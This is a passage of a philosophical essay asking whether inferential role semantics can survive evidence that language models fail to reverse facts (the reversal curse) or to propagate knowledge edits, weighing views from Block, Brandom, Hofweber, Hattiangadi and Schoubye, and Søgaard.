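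We could instead count only the inferences a model draws from its weights, which are the same in every conversation. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would then have only half an inferential role in GPT-4. But this would also turn ordinary lapses of memory into differences in meaning. Jack, who can't name the person in apartment 23-H, would mean something slightly different by "Beatrice Ogden" from a neighbour who remembers who lives there.

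A third option is to idealise. Role theorists already need a way to separate correct inferences from mistakes, because people are disposed to make mistakes, such as taking coyotes for dogs. Block mentions theorists who appeal to dispositions to correct earlier answers, and others who hope to describe roles without the errors, as the laws of free fall ignore friction. A defender could treat the reversal curse as an error of this kind. GPT-3 does give the right answer when the fact is in its prompt, which is a little like accepting a correction, although the correction doesn't last.

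Anyone who claims that something obstructed an inference the model can otherwise make needs independent evidence for it, or they could explain away any failure. Zhu and Liu's experiment provides that evidence for "father", because it traced the failures to word order and not to the inverse relation. When edits fail to propagate, damage from the editing tool is another possible explanation, but it accounts for only some of the failures.

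Holism makes the choice harder because it makes every disposition relevant to meaning. A theorist who wants to avoid holism has to separate the inferences that fix meaning from the rest. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that a language model could not make this distinction, because it learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" through the same mechanism, as patterns in text.

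But the same mechanism can produce different results. Zhu and Liu's models applied the link between "father" and "son" to families they had never seen it used for, whereas the fact that A is B's father concerns only A and B. A molecularist could use this difference to argue that the meaning of a relation word depends only on inferences that carry over to new names. On that view, the failure with Mary Lee Pfeiffer doesn't affect the meaning of "mother". This criterion is too broad as it stands, because the inference that a mother probably knows her child's birthday also carries over to new names, and few molecularists would want it in the definition.

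### Commitments that a speaker fails to follow

Brandom's normative theory is the easiest to reconcile with the experiments. On his view, someone who asserts that Ann is Norwegian is committed to what follows from it, whether or not they draw the conclusions. Other speakers keep track of these commitments, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping. If an edited model states that Ann is Norwegian but then names the head of state of the country it gave her before the edit, it has failed to honour a commitment, but its words can still mean exactly what ours do.

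This reply only works if a model can have commitments. Arai and Tsugawa argue that training on human feedback makes this possible. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher by minimising

L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one and r the score; σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all comparisons. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback as a sanction in Brandom's sense and conclude that people and models together establish what is correct for a model to say.

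Both answers in the formula respond to the same prompt, x, so the training never compares what the model says about Tom Cruise's mother with what it says about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. People may reject false answers one at a time, and they may notice a contradiction within a single conversation, but nothing in this training penalises answers to separate prompts for contradicting each other. These sanctions therefore seem to miss what matters most here, since holding speakers to the consequences of what they said earlier is a large part of scorekeeping.

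It is also unclear what would have the commitment. An edit isn't an assertion, so by itself it commits nobody to anything. Once a model has said that Ann is Norwegian, a user can hold it to that for the rest of the conversation, and since the statement is now in the prompt, the model has a good chance of drawing the right consequences from it. But the next conversation usually starts with no record of the statement, whereas a person's commitments carry over between conversations. The best candidate is therefore the model within a single conversation, but most of the failures are inconsistencies between separate conversations.

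Arai and Tsugawa see two other difficulties. Brandom reserves concepts for *sapient* creatures, which can reason with them, and Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models qualify. Brandom also refuses to reduce what speakers ought to do to what they are disposed to do, but Arai and Tsugawa suggest that a community's practice can look like a norm to its members and like a disposition to outsiders.

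One part of Brandom's theory seems to fit the reversal experiments closely, though Arai and Tsugawa don't make the connection. Brandom defines singular terms, such as names, by substitution. "The morning star is a planet" implies "the evening star is a planet", and the reverse inference is also valid, so the two expressions are singular terms. Predicates allow substitution in only one direction, as when "Ann is a surgeon" implies "Ann is a doctor". Arai and Tsugawa point out that models pick up such categories from text rather than identifying singular terms by substitution.

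We could test whether a model's names allow substitution in both directions, as Brandom requires of singular terms. Suppose we train the model on the statement that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, always with the name first. In one version of the test, we also teach it that Hawthorne was born in Lisbon, then ask where the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* was born. In a second version, we teach it that the composer was born in Lisbon, then ask where Hawthorne was born. Given the reversal curse, we would expect a model that is allowed to reason in writing to usually succeed only in the second version. The name and the description would then allow substitution in only one direction, as predicates do. A follower of Brandom could reply that the community's practice determines what counts as a name, but then the name's meaning would depend very little on the model.

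### Whether a role is enough for content

Millière and Buckner report that Block himself wondered whether an expression's role is its content or only helps to determine it. They add that the roles Block describes connect sensory inputs with behaviour, and that language models have neither in any straightforward sense.

If inferential role is only part of content, a gap in the role may leave the rest intact. In Block's two-factor theory, the external factor is the same for "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies", because Superman is Clark Kent, but the internal factor differs. The theory also gives a natural description of the reversal curse. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is a parent of Tom Cruise" and "Tom Cruise is a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" are true in exactly the same circumstances, but a model may use them differently. Meng and colleagues edited a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris.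 A two-factor theorist can say that the name still refers to the tower in Seattle and that the model now has false information about it.

The theorist still has to explain how a model trained on text gets the external factor. Fodor and Lepore also ask what links the factors, and why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but be true only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question. Knowledge editing makes the question less far-fetched, since a series of edits could in principle change most of a name's inferential role without changing its causal history.

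Fodor goes further, objecting that theories which stress searching a memory confuse words with what the words stand for. On such a theory, he says, the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" might as well be instructions for finding that sentence in a book in the New York Public Library, since the search only leads to more words. If Fodor is right, even a model that reversed every fact would show only that it can find sentences. Block answers that roles can extend into the world, or that the external factor can connect words to what they stand for.

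### Coherence as a condition on belief

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether the demand for coherence applies to language models at all. They distinguish being irrational from being *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because no norms of rationality apply to it.

On one view, whether a model's internal states are beliefs depends on what they are supposed to do. A belief is defective if it is false, but imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant is not defective, even though you aren't. The states of a model with only next-token training are supposed to help it predict text, and text is full of contradictions, so they are not beliefs and needn't be coherent. Training on human feedback that rewards truthfulness can give the states a new aim, and they can then become beliefs, which should be coherent.

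For degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues propose the formula

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability that the model gives to answers such as "yes" and "sure" when asked whether p is true, and ds(p) is the total for answers such as "no". They use an argument by James Joyce to show why these credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.9 to the statement that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is a parent of Tom Cruise, but 0.1 to the equivalent statement that he is her child. The *Brier score* is the sum of the squared differences between the credences and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The model scores 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 if both statements are true, and also 0.82 if both are false. Giving each statement 0.5 would score 0.5 in either case. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that score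 better whatever the facts are, so a system that aims at truth has a reason to avoid incoherence.

But the reversal curse need not involve this incoherence. The yes-or-no question contains both names, and Lin and colleagues found that models trained on name-first facts could often match names and descriptions when given both. A model might therefore give both statements the same credence and still be unable to name the son. Failing to produce an answer also isn't the same as believing something false. An edit that doesn't spread is a clearer case of incoherence. If a model gives Ann's country as Norway, gives the right head of state for Norway, and names someone else as Ann's head of state, its three answers can't all be true.

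Hofweber and colleagues regard an edit as something that happens to a model from outside, so the change itself is neither rational nor irrational. But they hold that coherence norms still apply to the resulting state. Their account implies, though they don't say so, that many of the best-known editing results can't show irrationality. Those results come from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which had no training for truthfulness and so count as arational on this account.

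Even a model trained for truthfulness faces competing demands, because it also learned to predict incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues think we can tell which demand explains a contradiction only by training models on text whose coherence we control, as Hase and colleagues did. But Hase and colleagues trained their model only on text, some of it deliberately false, so it isn't obvious that coherence norms apply to that model either.

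Herrmann and Levinstein, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, make coherence one of four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, along with accuracy, use, and a way of decoding the state that works across topics. On their view, an edited model may have no belief about Ann's country at all, whereas for Hofweber and colleagues it may have an incoherent one. Both views are about belief rather than what words mean, but Block connects the two through the principle of charity, which limits how much irrationality we can reasonably attribute to anyone. If even the best translation of a speaker's words leaves enough irrationality unexplained, the speaker's concepts may not match any of ours.

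### The generality constraint

Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thought in 1982 that sounds more threatening. According to his *generality constraint*, nobody can think that a is F unless they could also think that a is G, for every property G they can conceive of. Someone who can think that Ann is tall, and who knows what it is to be hungry, must be able to think that Ann is hungry. Millière and Buckner discuss a related idea, *systematicity*, which is that any speaker who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry".

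The constraint concerns which thoughts someone can entertain, not which facts they can recall, so reversal failures don't show that a model violates it. You can understand "Paul loves Jerry" without knowing whether he does. Millière and Buckner review the relevant tests, which measure compositional generalisation. In some, a model is trained on artificial data in which a word appears only as the subject of a sentence, then tested on sentences in which that word is the object. Standard transformers do almost perfectly on tests that put known words into familiar grammatical structures. They did very badly on tests that required new structures, though some of those failures came from quirks of the tests.

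A transformer can often understand a word in a new position even when it can't retrieve a fact from that position. Codebook symbols come closer to violating the constraint, because Lampinen and colleagues' models could recite rules that they couldn't follow. But the models succeeded once the definition was in the prompt, so they had the ability to use the symbol and lacked only the information at the right moment.

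### Sceptics for whom integration is beside the point

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject role-based meaning for models because, they argue, words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. Their argument doesn't depend on failed inferences. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, even if her listeners misunderstand her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think language models lack such intentions, including the unconscious kind that ordinary speakers have, so the models' outputs have only the meaning readers give them.

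Hattiangadi and Schoubye test Piantadosi and Hill's reply on "and", where role semantics looks strongest. Suppose a model always follows the rules for "and", inferring "A and B" from A together with B, and inferring each of A and B from "A and B". An electronic AND-gate follows the same pattern, because its output is on exactly when both inputs are on. Nobody thinks the gate means anything by this. The pattern amounts to the concept of conjunction only if A and B can be true or false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have already argued that a model's outputs cannot.

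If they are right, no experiment on reversal or editing could show whether a model's words have meaning, because even a perfectly integrated model would be just a very large arrangement of gates. They come closest to discussing this evidence when they remark that models can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions. They contrast this with Sita, who can phrase an answer in many ways but means the same thing by all of them.

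Holists have a good reply to the AND-gate argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that A and B must get their content before "and" can get its meaning. Holists think that all the words in a system get their meanings together, so they can agree that a single gate has no meaning. But this reply doesn't resolve the underlying worry. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, so the weights alone can't determine which meanings are right.

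They also argue, less convincingly, that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true of the vector that enters the first layer, but later layers keep adjusting it to fit the context, as Millière and Buckner explain.

### Where the positions differ

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five standard positions and adds a sixth, which he defends.

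| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Internal reference | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches the world's |
| External reference | Yes | Yes, because the model's words come from people who used them to refer |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only in models trained on human feedback |
| Søgaard's position | Yes | Yes, for both internal and external reasons |

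Søgaard places Piantadosi and Hill under inference only. He doesn't discuss Arai and Tsugawa or Hattiangadi and Schoubye, but the first pair seem to belong under inference only too, and the second under syntax only. Failures of integration matter most to the inference-only position, because on that view inferential links are the only meaning a model has. On the external view, a name can refer even if almost everything the model would infer from it is false.

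Søgaard says that a model has inferential meaning if it has a *world model*, a network of concepts that covers a good share of everyday life and has at least some relations we can recognise. Models with the reversal curse easily meet this standard, but a database such as Wikidata does too, which suggests that the standard tests for stored connections rather than the ability to draw inferences from them.

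He also argues that models must learn more than lists of sentences. They are too small to memorise all their training text, so they have to guess, and guessing well requires a model of the world. This argument works better for some words than for others. A rule that connects "mother" with "child" helps to predict millions of sentences, but no rule predicts who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, so a model can only memorise that fact. This fits the experimental results, in which the roles of names had much larger gaps than those of relation words.

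Søgaard's objection to the chatbots-only view also applies to Hofweber and colleagues, although he doesn't mention them. Suppose a model performs so well that training on human feedback leaves its weights unchanged. On the chatbots-only view, the trained copy would refer to things and the original would not, even though the two are identical. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, only the trained copy would have beliefs, and only its contradictions would be irrational. They could accept this, since they think a state's purpose depends on its history, but then no test of a model's answers could establish whether it is irrational.

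### Graded meaning

A defender of role semantics can accept the experimental results by changing what the theory requires of a role. The most familiar change is to require only similar meanings, not identical ones, as Block and Harman do for human speakers. A model missing a few inferential links would then mean nearly the same thing by "mother" as we do. Block admits that nobody has specified the dimensions of similarity or how they relate to one another.

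David Lewis suggested a simpler version, in which a word needs to support only most of the inferences that define it. Suppose we define "mother" by the inferences from "Ann is Ben's mother" to "Ann is a woman", "Ann is older than Ben" and "Ben is Ann's child". A model that lacked the last inference would still mean mother by the word. But "grandmother" also supports the first two, so it would fit the definition as well. Block notes the danger that more than one relation will fit.

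The idea that meaning comes in degrees becomes testable once someone chooses a measure. For several dozen relation words, we could list the inferences that people draw and count how many a model also draws, with new names and in both orders. If the count measures similarity of meaning, it should predict how accurately the model does other tasks, such as translating the word or following a new instruction that uses it, and it should predict this better than the word's frequency does. If a model's scores for different kinds of inference are unrelated, no single grade will describe its grasp of the word.

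### Roles relative to a context

A defender could also say that a word has a different role in each context, even within one model. Slocum and colleagues' model, for instance, would have one role for "gravity" when it solves physics problems and another when it criticises a text. This would make content relative to contexts as well as to speakers. Mueller (2014) argues in *Löst Brandoms Inferentialismus bedeutungsholistische Kommunikationsprobleme?* that inferentialism combined with holism already makes content relative to each speaker's perspective, which makes it hard to explain how speakers communicate.

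If this is right, then after an edit, success on one consequence should predict success on another more strongly when both questions belong to the same context than when they don't. Like the conditions in an access table, the contexts have to be few and fairly general, and the editing results are hard to sort into contexts of that kind.

Relative roles would also make it too easy to avoid contradiction. Most of us would say that a model contradicts itself if it relies on the inverse cube law in one context and rejects it in the other, but it doesn't if "gravity" has different meanings in the two contexts.

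### Roles with a direction

The last revision builds the experimental result into the theory. Block's roles already have one kind of direction, because they distinguish inferences that lead to a sentence from inferences that start from it. A defender could add a direction within sentences, so that a name's role distinguishes facts a model can recall when given the name from facts for which it can only produce the name as an answer.

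Suppose we train a model on twenty facts about an invented person, always with the person's name as the answer. If the name's role is directional, the model should fail at almost any open question that starts from the name, including questions that combine several of the facts. Now suppose we also train it on one unrelated fact that starts with the name. If each link is separate, only answers about the new fact should improve. But if Wang and Sun are right that the model represents the same person differently as a subject and as an answer, a few sentences of this kind might connect the two representations and also improve answers about the other twenty facts.

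This revision has the awkward consequence that "A is B" and "B is A" differ in meaning for any speaker who can use one more easily than the other. That would include people, at least for the related word pairs that Popov and colleagues tested, where practice in one direction didn't help with the other. A two-factor theorist can make the consequence easier to accept by adding that the two sentences still have the same truth conditions.
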